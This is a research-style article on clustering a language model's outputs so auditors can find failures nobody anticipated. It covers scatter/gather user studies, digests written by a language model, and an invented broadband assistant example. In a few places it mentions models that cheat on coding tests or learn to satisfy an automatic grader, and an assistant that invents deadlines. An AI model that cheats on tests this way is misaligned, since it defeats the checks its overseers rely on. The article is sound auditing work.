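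Relevant documents could pass the neighbour test by forming many tight pairs, yet the pairs could lie so far apart that no cluster could hold them all. *A New Measure of the Cluster Hypothesis* (2009) therefore recommends also measuring how close the relevant documents are across the whole collection. An auditor can run both checks after finding a failure mode. If 20 known cases of invented citations have few neighbours with the same fault, or lie in pairs all over the collection, further browsing with the same embeddings is a poor way to find the rest.

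Neural embeddings have not removed the problem. In MS MARCO, a test collection of short web passages, a program that opens the clusters closest to a query has to open 175 of them to recover 90 percent of the top ten results, according to *LSTM-based Selective Dense Text Retrieval Guided by Sparse Lexical Retrieval* (2025). A person choosing from five or ten digests cannot open that many.

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) is closer to an auditor's situation because it describes clusters of query-document pairs. An output is also a pair, made up of a prompt and a response, and whether it is a failure often depends on how the two fit together. The embedding model was instructed to judge relevance, but the clusters were still far from pure. Among the clusters with mostly relevant pairs, about four in five had a purity of roughly 0.61 or less, meaning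 that at least about 39 percent of their pairs were irrelevant.

### When do users benefit?

Later studies of scatter/gather were somewhat larger. Ke and colleagues had 24 people do search tasks with two versions, one using Buckshot and the other using their own algorithm, LAIR2. LAIR2 runs in constant time on average, and on one processor it was several hundred times faster than a version of Buckshot running on many. Users preferred LAIR2's clusters and felt that it took less effort and helped them more with the tasks. But these are opinions, and people can like a set of clusters without finding more in it.

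Gong, Ke and Khare (2012), in *Studying scatter/gather browsing for web search*, compared scatter/gather with a classic web search system. Each of their 24 participants used both, and 11 considered scatter/gather more effective because it sorted the results and filtered out useless ones. Gong, Ke and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive search result clustering*, had 24 college students use both kinds of system. The students found scatter/gather harder to use, but they finished their tasks more efficiently with it and typed fewer search words. It helped most when the subject was unfamiliar or the students had trouble putting what they wanted into a query. The two papers are so alike in design and findings that they may partly describe the same sessions, so they may not be independent evidence.

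An auditor looking for an unanticipated failure mode is in much the same position as those students. *Academic information retrieval using citation clusters* (2022) cites a related study with a similar result. A visual display of academic search results, partly based on clusters, made people faster and more satisfied on complex tasks but not on simple ones.

The largest of these experiments also had the most discouraging results. In *Evaluation of a Scatter/Gather Interface for Supporting Distinct Health Information Search Tasks*, Zhang, Broussard and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 40 people without medical training to an ordinary search interface or one with scatter/gather. Each person did two simple look-ups and two exploratory tasks. The scatter/gather group largely overlooked the clusters, the keywords and the re-clustering button. On the exploratory tasks, they rephrased their queries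 less often and visited more general-purpose sites, but otherwise the two groups behaved and performed alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expected a search engine and used the interface as one, and that the new features took a lot of mental effort.

So this experiment shows more about whether people will choose to use scatter/gather unprompted than about how well it works for those who use it. An auditor would have a reason to use the clusters and could get some training first. Use may also grow with habit, which a laboratory session of an hour or two would miss. Marti Hearst's textbook *Search User Interfaces* describes a two-month study of Findex, a related tool that groups search results by shared phrases. The 16 participants used the groups for 26 percent of their queries overall, but for up to 39 percent in the last weeks.

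The Findex users also took almost twice as long to open their first result when they used the groups, but they then more often opened several results. Users of Grouper, a similar tool, showed the same pattern. Clusters seem to make the first interesting document harder to find and similar ones easier. For an auditor, the first case of a new failure mode is the hard one to find, and these studies give little reason to expect clusters to help with that.

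Many users dislike clusters. In the comparisons that Hearst reviews, people preferred categories that someone had designed in advance. In *Clustering Versus Faceted Categories For Information Exploration*, she shows why with a search for chicken recipes on Clusty, a search engine that clustered its results. The clusters included "Crockpot" and "Barbeque/Grilled" but none for baking or frying, and "Italian" but no other cuisine. The "Salad" cluster contained a group called "Cakes".

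But Hearst also gives an example in which clusters have the advantage. On 16 September 2005, shortly after Hurricane Katrina, a search for "New Orleans" on Clusty produced "Hurricane" as the top cluster, ahead of "Hotels" and "University". A fixed set of travel categories, such as hotels and restaurants, would not have included one for the disaster. The hurricane dominated news about the city, however, whereas an unanticipated failure mode may affect only a handful of outputs.

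### What the results predict for an audit

The results conflict less than they seem to. Pirolli and colleagues had people browse a whole collection, which was slow and often turned up nothing useful. Hearst and Pedersen clustered a few hundred search results and found that the relevant documents mostly ended up together. The results differ largely because of how much users had to discard by reading digests. Someone browsing a whole collection has to make a long series of choices, most of them based on vague digests, but a query removes nearly all the irrelevant material before the user makes the first choice.

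Wrong choices could matter more in larger collections, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an auditor gathers one of five equal clusters in each round and picks the right one 68 percent of the time, as the Berkeley students did. Starting from 250 outputs, one choice leads to a cluster of 50, which is small enough to read. Starting from 10,000, it takes three choices to reach a cluster of 80, and the chance of getting all three right is 0.68³, or about 31 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because the early clusters are large and their digests vague. Gathering two or three clusters at a time is safer but takes more rounds.

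An audit should therefore go better if the auditor uses the first scatter to survey the full collection and then narrows it by other means. The auditor could keep only the outputs with unexpectedly low scores, those that led to complaints, or those that contain a suspicious phrase noticed during the survey. A few hundred outputs selected this way would resemble the search results in Hearst and Pedersen's study. But a filter can also remove the failure. A model that cheats on a test may score well, so an auditor who clusters only the low scores would miss it.

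A deeper reason to expect less from an audit is that participants in these experiments usually had a topic in front of them and could compare its words with the words in a digest. Even the Berkeley students, who did this well, knew what they were looking for. An auditor looking for an unanticipated failure mode has no such description to compare with a digest. The diagrams from Pirolli and colleagues' experiment are the evidence closest to the auditor's task, because they measured what people noticed without looking for it. But those people noticed subjects, and nobody has shown that they would have noticed errors.

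The studies were also small. Only eight people used scatter/gather in Pirolli and colleagues' experiment, and half of them had extra tasks that changed how they worked. The evidence on choosing clusters comes from four students. Many participants were students, and the tasks were short. An experienced auditor who spends a week with one model's outputs might do considerably better, or might get so used to the model's style that they no longer notice odd answers.

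The results are even harder to apply because the interfaces are old. *Knowledge Navigator* (2024) attributes the limited adoption of scatter/gather to its keyword digests, and a language model can now write a description of each cluster instead. Users in 1996 may also have spent some of the extra time waiting for the computer. But search has improved too, and current tools can find documents that match a query in meaning without sharing its words. Without a new comparison, we can't tell which method has improved more.

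## How does an auditor run it on model outputs?

An audit follows the same cycle as the August 1990 session, but the auditor has to assemble the collection first and check answers against the facts along the way. Nobody appears to have published a complete scatter/gather audit. The closest procedure is the guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues, and newer clustering tools supply most of what it leaves out.

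### Choosing the outputs

The auditor can take outputs from deployment logs, test prompts or training transcripts. Deployment logs contain failures that users met in practice, including some that followed requests no tester would think of. But the logs also contain personal data, don't include correct answers, and don't exist before launch. Test prompts work before launch, and the auditor can choose questions with known answers and run each one many times. But the auditor will see only the failures those prompts provoke, so a set written around known risks is poorly suited to finding unknown ones. Training transcripts show behaviour while developers can still correct it, such as a model learning to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. But the model keeps changing during training, so the final version may no longer have the failure.

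For an assistant already in use, logs are the better starting point. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) presents Policy Projector, a tool that plots pairs of prompts and responses on a map. It accepts outputs from logs or test prompts. The paper's running example involves a feature that has not launched, so its designer generates outputs from a public set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

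A random sample of the logs keeps the true proportions, which the auditor needs for estimating how common a failure is, but it contains few examples of rare situations. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling these when they matter, for example if mental health crises make up only 5 percent of a chatbot's conversations. The auditor must then record the sampling rate for each category, because the proportions no longer match real use. The auditor should also find out which standing instructions, tools and length limits the model had. Otherwise, behavior that followed an instruction may look like a failure.

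### Cleaning the collection

Duplicates waste reading time and can form clusters of their own. If two outputs have the same prompt and the same response, the auditor can safely remove one and keep a count, since a wrong answer sent 300 times matters more than one sent once. Matching responses alone are not enough, because "Yes, that's fine" may be right after one question and wrong after another. It's safer to link near-duplicates than to delete them, because two answers may differ only in a date, and the date may be the error.

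Dubois and colleagues deleted empty and incomplete runs from their collection. An auditor would do better to move them to a separate pile, because an answer that breaks off halfway is also a failure. It would also help to put refusals in their own pile. Lam and colleagues found that refusals group together when the software embeds only the responses, so they could take up a cluster in round after round. The auditor reads the refusals alongside their prompts to find reasonable requests that the model turned down. No filter will catch every refusal, but the first scatter may group together some of those it misses.

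The auditor should also replace names and account numbers with placeholders, but leave dates and prices alone.

### Representing and clustering

The software then computes an embedding for each output. The choice of text to embed (the prompt, the response or a summary) affects which differences the clusters can show. Long transcripts may need to be split into parts, each labeled with the transcript it came from.

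The auditor can fix the number of clusters or let the software choose it. *HERCULES* (Petnehazi and Aradi, 2025), a program that builds a hierarchy of clusters and has a language model describe each one, offers both options. A fixed number makes the reading time predictable. An automatic choice may fit the collection better, but it can produce more clusters than a person can compare. *Knowledge Navigator*, which uses an automatic method, produced about 74 relevant clusters per scientific topic and needed a further step to group them under broader themes. Eight or ten clusters per round is more practical for browsing by hand.

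Knowledge Navigator's method can also put a text in more than one cluster. An output about both billing and cancellation then stays in the collection if the auditor keeps either cluster, though the auditor will read some outputs more than once. HERCULES has an optional step that recalculates each cluster's centre from its most central members. An auditor should leave this step off because, like the trimmed profiles in the 1992 Scatter/Gather paper, it reduces the influence of odd texts.

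### Digests in sentences

The digest has changed most since 1992. *Knowledge Navigator* replaces keywords with text from a language model, which reads the titles and abstracts in a cluster, writes a description and then derives a short name from it. In one test, the model received groups of papers that medical experts had judged relevant to the same COVID-19 topic. Its names matched the experts' topics 88 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for randomly mixed groups. The names for the random groups were mostly broad phrases about COVID-19 research, so a vague digest may mean that the cluster has no common subject. But the experts' groups were tidy and each had a subject, and a model that can name a subject may still overlook a failure.

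Sentences do have an advantage for auditing, because they can describe what the answers claim. An auditor can check the claim described in "Answers on whether travellers need a transit visa, most of which say no", whereas the keywords "visa, passport, airport" show only the topic.

The quality of the cluster digests depends a lot on the instructions given to the model. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reproduces prompts for sorting users' requests by topic, and one tells the model to ignore sentiment, style and difficulty. That instruction would be a mistake here, because an auditor wants a description of what the answers promise or advise and how they differ. Another prompt, which is worth copying, gives the model examples from inside the cluster and similar ones from outside, and asks for a description that covers the first set and excludes the second. Without the outside examples, the model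 might give two neighbouring clusters the same digest, such as "questions about cancelling".

The model usually receives only a sample of each cluster. HERCULES can pick the members closest to the centre, which show clearly what a typical answer looks like, or random members, which represent the whole cluster more fairly. HERCULES also shortens long texts, so an error in an answer's last paragraph might never reach the model. For large clusters, it can add summaries of the smaller clusters inside them, but a detail such as a wrong date can easily disappear when a model summarises summaries.

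A digest should therefore show some members that fit the cluster badly. *ProxAnn* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a person reads typical documents from a cluster, names the category, and then judges seven more documents spread evenly from the best fit to the worst. An auditor who reads five outputs per cluster could similarly take two from near the centre, two from the edge and one at random. The random one is necessary because an answer with an invented fact may be otherwise ordinary, and so may lie between the centre and the edge.

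Keywords are still useful as a check. *From High Recall to High Utility* (2026), a paper on grouping statements of what customers want, keeps them beside the model's descriptions so that a reviewer can see why statements were grouped together. It suggests judging keywords by coverage (whether they capture what a cluster's members contain) and distinctiveness (whether neighbouring clusters get different keywords). An auditor can also apply both tests to whole digests.

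*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) flags a cluster as incoherent if representative members don't support its summary. This catches digests that are plainly wrong, but a cluster with three serious exceptions among 200 members would pass. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) has a stricter check, a multiple-choice quiz in which a person sees the main papers in a cluster and picks its label from four options. One version of the quiz uses model-written labels and the other uses keywords. A colleague of the auditor could take the same kind of quiz, matching a handful of outputs from each cluster to its digest. If the colleague can't pick the right digests, the auditor shouldn't use those digests to decide what to discard.

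Dubois and colleagues warn that language models used as readers sometimes report content that isn't in a transcript, so the prompt should require them to cite the passage. They also warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. It is therefore sensible to have a different company's model write the digests.

### Selecting and reading

A confirmed failure is the best reason to gather a cluster. If the first round doesn't reveal one, the auditor can gather the clusters where a mistake would do the most harm, along with any whose digests are too vague to judge. Gathering two or three at once doesn't add to the reading if the next scatter again produces ten clusters, but those clusters will be larger than if the auditor had gathered only one.

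Letting a language model discard clusters by itself would be risky. The model in Knowledge Navigator rejected 261 clusters as irrelevant to the user's topic, and a biologist confirmed only 229 of those decisions. So about one rejection in eight was wrong, even though the model had been given a topic, which an auditor looking for an unanticipated failure mode could not provide.

After each selection, the new digests should focus on how the clusters differ, because the remaining outputs cover much of the same subject.

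An auditor can establish a failure only from whole outputs. The auditor needs the prompt, the full response and a reliable reference, such as the company's terms and conditions, because a reader who doesn't know the rules can't tell an invented one from a real one. For very long transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others. Reading the five turns before and after a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading everything.

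### Groupings of the auditor's own

The software may measure similarity differently than the auditor would. In Policy Projector, users can define a "concept" in words or by picking examples from the map, and a language model finds the outputs that match. The tool can then place outputs with the same concept closer together on the map.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 12 people who worked on AI safety at Apple. In hour-long sessions, the participants examined 400 emails and text messages, each with a model's summary, and looked for situations that the safety rules did not cover. All of them found gaps beyond those they had already listed using a set of harm categories and their own experience. Some gaps involved faulty behaviour, such as summaries that assumed the wrong gender. The study had no comparison group, and the participants had already spent time thinking about gaps, so it's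 unclear from the study how much the map contributed. The participants defined 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct, which is a reason to use more than one auditor.

In *Crystallizing Schemas with Teleoscope*, Lee, Bucci and colleagues describe a tool for researchers who study large collections of Reddit posts, in which the user's groups change the clustering itself. The user drags posts into groups, and the software clusters the collection, treating posts in the same group as close and posts in different groups as distant. An auditor could put a few doubtful answers in one group and sound answers on the same subject in another, then see how the software sorts the rest. This can only work if the embeddings reflect the difference between doubtful and sound answers.

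Teleoscope users can also write an imaginary post and rank the real posts by how similar they are to it. An auditor who suspects that an assistant invents fees could write a typical false answer and look for real answers like it.

Such tools take effort to use. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared several ways of finding topics in text. One of them, BASS, seemed to help users most but also required a lot of human supervision. Imposed groups can also hide what the auditor hasn't thought of. Lam and colleagues warn that arranging outputs by concept can obscure patterns in the original text. One of Teleoscope's users worried about "deciding what your findings might be", but was reassured by the clustering feature, which brought up neighbouring topics. An auditor should let the software form the clusters in the first round and impose groups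 later, once they have a suspicion to follow up.

### Writing down a failure mode and stopping

When several outputs show the same fault, the auditor writes down the suspected failure mode with a name, a definition, the outputs that show it, and a similar output that doesn't. The output without the fault makes the definition more precise. The auditor can then test the definition on fresh outputs.

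A language model can use the definition to look for more cases. Lam and colleagues tested this with ten concepts from their study and 300 labelled examples. Average recall was 99.2 percent and average precision was 67.2 percent, so about a third of the matches were wrong. Recall would probably be lower on a full collection. The model had flagged only about 3 percent of the 400 cases for each concept, but flagged cases made up a much larger share of the examples the researchers checked, so they had fewer chances to find a missed case. The matches give an auditor candidates to read, but not a reliable count of cases.

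Deciding when to stop is harder. Lee and colleagues use saturation, the point at which new documents add nothing and users stop finding "signposts", exceptions that show where one group ends and another begins. Saturation suits research into common themes but is a weak guide for rare failures, because an auditor can read hundreds of sound answers about refunds without learning anything about visas. A limit set in advance, such as three rounds and 150 outputs, is easier to defend, as long as the auditor reports it with the result.

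An auditor should spend part of the budget on repeating the search. Lam and colleagues labelled 338 transcripts with ten of 18 known harm categories, withheld the other eight and had a language model suggest what was missing. One run recovered 40 percent of the withheld categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5 percent. Each run took about a minute and cost 13 cents. A search guided by a person's choices is slower and more expensive to repeat, but finding nothing in one such search is probably just as weak a reason to stop.

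### An invented example

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 answers from a broadband company's customer-service assistant, left after cleaning. Ten of them state a cancellation deadline that isn't in the company's terms, and the auditor doesn't know about this problem. Each scatter produces ten clusters, and the auditor reads five outputs from each cluster.

In the first round, the digests describe answers about topics such as bills, faults, routers and passwords. The auditor reads 50 outputs, which all seem sound. The auditor gathers "cancelling a contract" and "moving house" and makes a note to return to "bills", since bad advice on any of the three could cost customers money.

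The second round divides these 1,600 answers more finely. One digest reads: "Customers whose new address has no coverage. The answers explain that they can cancel without a fee." An answer listed below it, among the members that fit badly, tells a customer to cancel by the 20th of the month. The auditor finds no such rule in the terms, and the company confirms there is none. This could be an isolated error, so the auditor gathers this cluster and a similar one about contracts that are ending.

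In the third round, a cluster of 24 answers covers what to do before a moving date. The auditor reads five of them. Three give a deadline, each a different one, which suggests that the assistant is making them up. The auditor then reads the other 19 and finds three more that give a deadline.

| Round | Answers clustered | Answers read | Answers gathered | Invented deadlines among those gathered |
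|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,600 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 50 | 300 | 7 |
| 3 | 300 | 50 | 24 | 6 |

The auditor can't see the last column during the audit. Four of the ten cases dropped out, one of them in the "bills" cluster, but the remaining six are enough to describe the failure mode. Ranking all 10,000 answers by closeness to those six might recover some of the missing four.

The auditor had to read 150 outputs over the three rounds, plus the 19 at the end. They were also lucky that the five answers from the "no coverage" cluster included an incorrect one, since there would otherwise have been little reason to gather that cluster.

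To depend less on luck, the auditor could follow every path to the same depth, gathering each cluster separately. That takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 clusterings, which produce 1,110 digests. At five outputs per digest, the auditor would read up to 5,550 outputs, or fewer if some appear more than once. If the clusters were equal in size, each of the 1,000 clusters in the third round would hold ten outputs, and the auditor would read five of them, or half the collection. As a compromise, the auditor could open all ten clusters from the first round but follow only one path onward from each.

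| Plan | Clusterings | Digests | Outputs read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 3 | 30 | 150 | 2.5 hours |
| One path from each first-round cluster | 21 | 210 | up to 1,050 | 17.5 hours |
| Every path | 111 | 1,110 | up to 5,550 | 92.5 hours |

Reading all 10,000 answers would take about 167 hours. Following every path saves less than half of that time, and the auditor still has to read the digests. The method saves a lot of time only if the auditor leaves most clusters unopened, and the failure may be in one of those clusters.

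### What to log

Model-written digests add to the record that a repeatable session needs, because the same model may describe the same cluster differently the next day. For this example, the auditor should save, besides the clustering settings:

- the source and dates of the answers, the assistant's version and instructions, the sampling rule, and a list of everything removed or set aside;
- the members of every cluster in each round, with the digest exactly as the auditor saw it, the prompt behind it and the version of the model that wrote it;
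- the identifier of each answer read, the auditor's verdict and the reference that settled it;
- a reason for gathering each cluster or leaving it behind.

The reasons matter most in the first round. A second auditor who reads that "bills" was left for later knows where to start.

Some current tools keep much of this record automatically. *Analysis Plans*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a format that stores each search or clustering step in a script, along with its inputs, prompts and results. Anyone can read the script, change a step and run it again. Unchanged steps reuse their saved results, which reproduces the session but doesn't test whether the model would write the same digests again. To test that, the second auditor has to generate new digests.

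Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the guide to a related tool that can sort failures into ever finer clusters, treats the stored plan as an audit trail from each claim back to the transcripts. It also notes that a step can cite only the items passed directly to it, so a digest based on summaries can't cite the original outputs unless the auditor passes those along too.

Teleoscope logs every action and lets a colleague copy a whole workspace. In a six-month trial, three nursing researchers explored the posts separately, then compared their choices and merged the results. Two auditors could work the same way. They would start from the same first scatter and choose clusters independently, so one might open "bills" while the other opens "moving house".

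## What should the clusters be based on?

If the first scatter spreads a failure over all ten clusters, auditors who start from it will struggle to find that failure. Outputs with the same fault form a cluster only if the similarity measure reflects what they have in common, and ordinary embeddings mostly reflect topic.

The ten invented cancellation deadlines in the broadband example ended up in the clusters on cancelling, moving house and bills. An answer about moving house that gives an invented deadline of the 20th is much more like the hundreds of sound answers about moving house than like an answer about a final bill that also gives an invented date.

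Suppose 90 percent of each embedding's squared length comes from entries that encode the subject, and the other 10 percent from entries that encode the assistant's conduct. Two answers on the same subject with unrelated conduct then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while two answers with the same conduct on unrelated subjects have a similarity of 0.1. An answer that invents a deadline is therefore closer to sound answers on its own subject than to an answer that invents a deadline on an unrelated one. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the software will tend to group by subject as long as the subjects differ.

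Now suppose a language model first replaces each answer with one line about what the assistant did, such as "Told a customer to cancel by a certain date". The answers with invented deadlines get almost identical lines. If 60 of the 10,000 answers get a line like this, including all ten with the fault, an auditor who isolates those 60 will find that one in six is wrong, compared with about one in 180 in the two subject clusters gathered in the first round. The auditor still has to check the deadlines against the company's terms, because an answer with a real deadline gets the same line.

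### Comparing the raw text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings produced groups about time and speed, money, and counting objects. They then tried an embedding model that accepts instructions and instructed it to represent the style of reasoning, but the clusters were still about time, money and objects. That model dates from 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

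Clustering on raw text doesn't require the auditor to have a prior idea of the failure. It should work best for failures tied to a subject, but even there the results are mixed. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, identified subjects on which a language model got at least a third of its answers wrong. They then tested whether four methods could rediscover these subjects, and had another model score the resulting descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

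IntegrAI clusters embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster. It never scored above 3.25, and the researchers found that descriptions scoring 3 often omit key aspects. Another clustering method scored between 1.67 and 4.53, depending on the data. Adding the tested model's written reasoning to the questions raised IntegrAI's score in three of seven cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. The weaknesses the methods had to find were in school standards and exam subjects, which should have suited embeddings better than a failure that cuts across subjects.

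### Comparing what the model did

Zhong and colleagues tested the value of summaries by removing them from Hodoscope, a tool that orders actions for review. They measured the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour in that order over ten random halves of the data.

| Position of the first confirmed misbehaviour | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope with summaries | 1 | 4 | 3 |
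| Hodoscope with raw text | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, Hodoscope with raw text did no better than a random order. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, it was still far better than random. The choice of model mattered little. Switching to GPT-4o-mini for the summaries and to an older embedding model gave positions of 2, 2 and 4. But all the Hodoscope figures also depend on its comparison between groups of outputs, so they don't show how much summaries alone would help in scatter/gather.

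The model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words each, one for the action and one for its apparent purpose. It must mention if the action failed, and it must leave out the names of files, libraries and functions as well as the content of successful results. To calibrate these instructions, Zhong and colleagues collected pairs of harmless actions that did the same thing in different projects, and checked that each pair's summaries clustered together. An auditor can do the same with pairs of sound answers, without knowing of any failure.

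The rule about content would not work for the broadband audit, though. "Explained how to cancel a contract" is a fair summary of an answer with an invented deadline, but it leaves out the deadline. The auditor must therefore decide in advance which kinds of detail the summaries should keep, such as dates, prices, promises and cited sources. The wording of the instructions can also push the summaries towards one kind of explanation. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), the prompt for describing a wrong answer asks for a weakness in the model's thinking and discourages descriptions such as "the model selected the wrong answer", which could hide a mechanical fault.

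Summaries can also retain too much of the subject. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) clustered 700 descriptions of failures by teams of AI agents, based on the words in the descriptions. It used 16 clusters because that was the smallest number at which a single type of task dominated each cluster. A kind of failure that occurred in all three types of task would then be split between clusters. Shortening a text is not enough by itself. *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada, 2024) found that summarising documents first did not consistently improve clustering by topic, though an auditor would summarise for a different purpose, which is to remove the topic.

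### Comparing the errors

If the auditor knows the right answers, the representation can include the error. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates questions with checkable answers and collects those that a model gets wrong. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and the tool embeds this description together with the question. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups failures that lie close together and leaves the rest unclustered.

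To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and a few from the cluster's edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the failure stops.

Huang and colleagues checked the clusters with an intruder test. Five annotators saw sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the intruder 93 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by guessing. But the embedding includes the question, so the clusters may partly reflect subject matter, and the annotators may have spotted the intruder by its subject instead of its error. For example, one of GPT-5.2's clusters is about "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which is a subject, not a type of error. ProbeLLM also creates many questions by slightly changing one that the model has already failed,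 and these near-copies would probably cluster together under any representation. A comparison with embeddings of the questions alone would show how much the error descriptions add.

For the five models with published figures, between 32 and 51 percent of the failures remained unclustered. An auditor should read some of these too, since a rare failure mode may not have enough cases to form a cluster. The clusters also depend somewhat on the settings. Huang and colleagues looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55 to 82 percent of the settings, depending on the model.

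Customer-service logs lack correct answers, but the auditor could have a language model compare each output with the company's terms and describe any conflict. Descriptions such as "gives a deadline that isn't in the terms" would group the ten cases very well. However, the comparison would already have found the failures, and clustering would only sort them. Clustering could still group hundreds of separate errors into a few failure modes that nobody anticipated, but it couldn't reveal an error that the comparison missed.

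### Comparing which models fail

FailureScope groups questions mainly by which of 18 models fail them. Saban represents each question by joining an embedding of its text, multiplied by α, to its list of passes and failures, multiplied by 1 − α. Both parts have length 1 before they are multiplied, so with α at 0.1, the text makes up 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1 percent, of the combined vector's squared length.

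| α | Share of text | Clusters | Clusters with questions from several benchmarks | Questions left unclustered | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16 | 81% | 20% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 25 | 87% | 3% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 14 | 79% | 24% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12 | 67% | 26% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 8 | 25% | 16% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100% | 15 | 40% | 45% | 0.09 |

The silhouette score in the last column measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

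(b − a) / max(a, b)

An item with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The silhouette of a whole clustering is the average over all items.

Saban uses the 25 clusters at α = 0.1. Their silhouette is 0.119, so a typical question is only about 12 percent closer to its own cluster than to the next one. One cluster held 278 questions, 22 percent of the collection, and Saban had to split it in two. He also had a second language model judge whether sampled questions from an earlier version of the clusters fitted their cluster's label. Overall, 55 percent fitted, but only 30 percent of those from the parts of the largest cluster did.

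To show that the score of 0.119 is more than chance, Saban shuffled each model's results among the questions 1,000 times. In a rerun that scored 0.140, the average after shuffling was −0.085, and no shuffle scored as high as the original. But he kept the original clusters instead of fitting new ones to the shuffled data. Clusters fitted to one set of data will usually fit a shuffled version poorly, even if the original groups mean little.

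A high silhouette can be just as misleading. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, because twelve of the models had results for only three of the six benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Using zeros instead raised the silhouette to 0.774, but zero also stands for a failure, so this counts every missing result as a failure and makes many questions look alike. The silhouette measures how compact the clusters are in the chosen representation, so an auditor can't use it to choose the representation. Jiang and colleagues avoid the silhouette for a similar reason. They give a language model only the descriptions of the clusters, have it assign each text to one, and count how many texts it puts back in their original cluster.

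The missing results also limit what the pass/fail patterns can distinguish. In MBPP, a programming benchmark, the four leading models that Saban used to select hard questions all failed the same 453 questions. Twelve other models had no results for MBPP. Only the remaining two models' results could vary across these questions, so the 453 questions have at most four patterns. Within each pattern, only the text can separate the questions, so the clusters again depend on subject.

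Some of the clusters may reflect faults in the grading rather than failures of the models, though an auditor would want to know about those too. MBPP and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, account for 809 of the 836 questions that all four leading models failed, and leading models usually do well on both. In a category on business governance, Claude Sonnet failed every question, while Llama-3 70B, an older open model, failed only 7 percent. Saban graded Claude's answers with his own checks and took Llama's results from a public leaderboard, so a difference in grading may explain the gap. He suspects a similar fault in a cluster of 21 dialogue tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed.

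This approach requires graded answers to the same questions from many models, so an auditor with logs from only one assistant can't use it. It also can't detect errors that the graders mark as correct.

### Comparing features inside a language model

A language model processes a text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token internally as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly all the entries are zero. Its training rewards it for reconstructing the original list from the few entries that remain. If x is the original list and a the longer one, then

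a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂

where x̂ is the reconstruction, σ is a simple non-linear function, and training sets the W's and b's. Each entry of a, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs or polite hedging.

Jiang and colleagues use these features as labels for texts. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 features, and record each feature's highest value in the text. The texts can come from any model, so an auditor doesn't need access to the audited model's internals. For clustering, the researchers note only whether each feature is present, and measure similarity as the number of features two texts share divided by the number that occur in either.

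Suppose one broadband answer has the features "moving house", "new address", "contract", "deadline" and "command", and another has "bill", "direct debit", "contract", "deadline" and "command". They share three of their seven distinct features, so their similarity is 0.43. A sound answer with only "moving house", "new address" and "contract" shares three of five with the first, for a higher similarity of 0.6. If the auditor keeps only "deadline" and "command", the first two answers have a similarity of 1, and the sound answer shares no features with either.

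For the 1,000 maths solutions, Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters now reflected how the solutions were written. One group used words such as "first" and "then", another used "so" and "since", and a third went straight to the calculations. An earlier account of the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, describes a test with 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style. By choosing features, the team could cluster the paragraphs by any of the four, while ordinary embeddings mostly grouped them by topic. But on real collections of tweets, the clusters did not match the known sentiments or emotions.

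Features can also separate texts that discuss a fault from texts that exhibit it. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed repetitive loops, whereas the features led to one that kept repeating the same French phrase.

The most relevant result for an auditor came from looking for features that occur together more often than expected. In the training data of a model called Tulu 3, the researchers found that features for maths and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appeared in answers to maths problems. They then tested the model and found that it had learned to add the sentence, sometimes even to answers about programming. Nobody had set the software to look for this pattern, and a language model that searched the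 same data for correlations did not find it. The behaviour is harmless and the method was not clustering, but auditors hope to find unanticipated behaviour of this kind.

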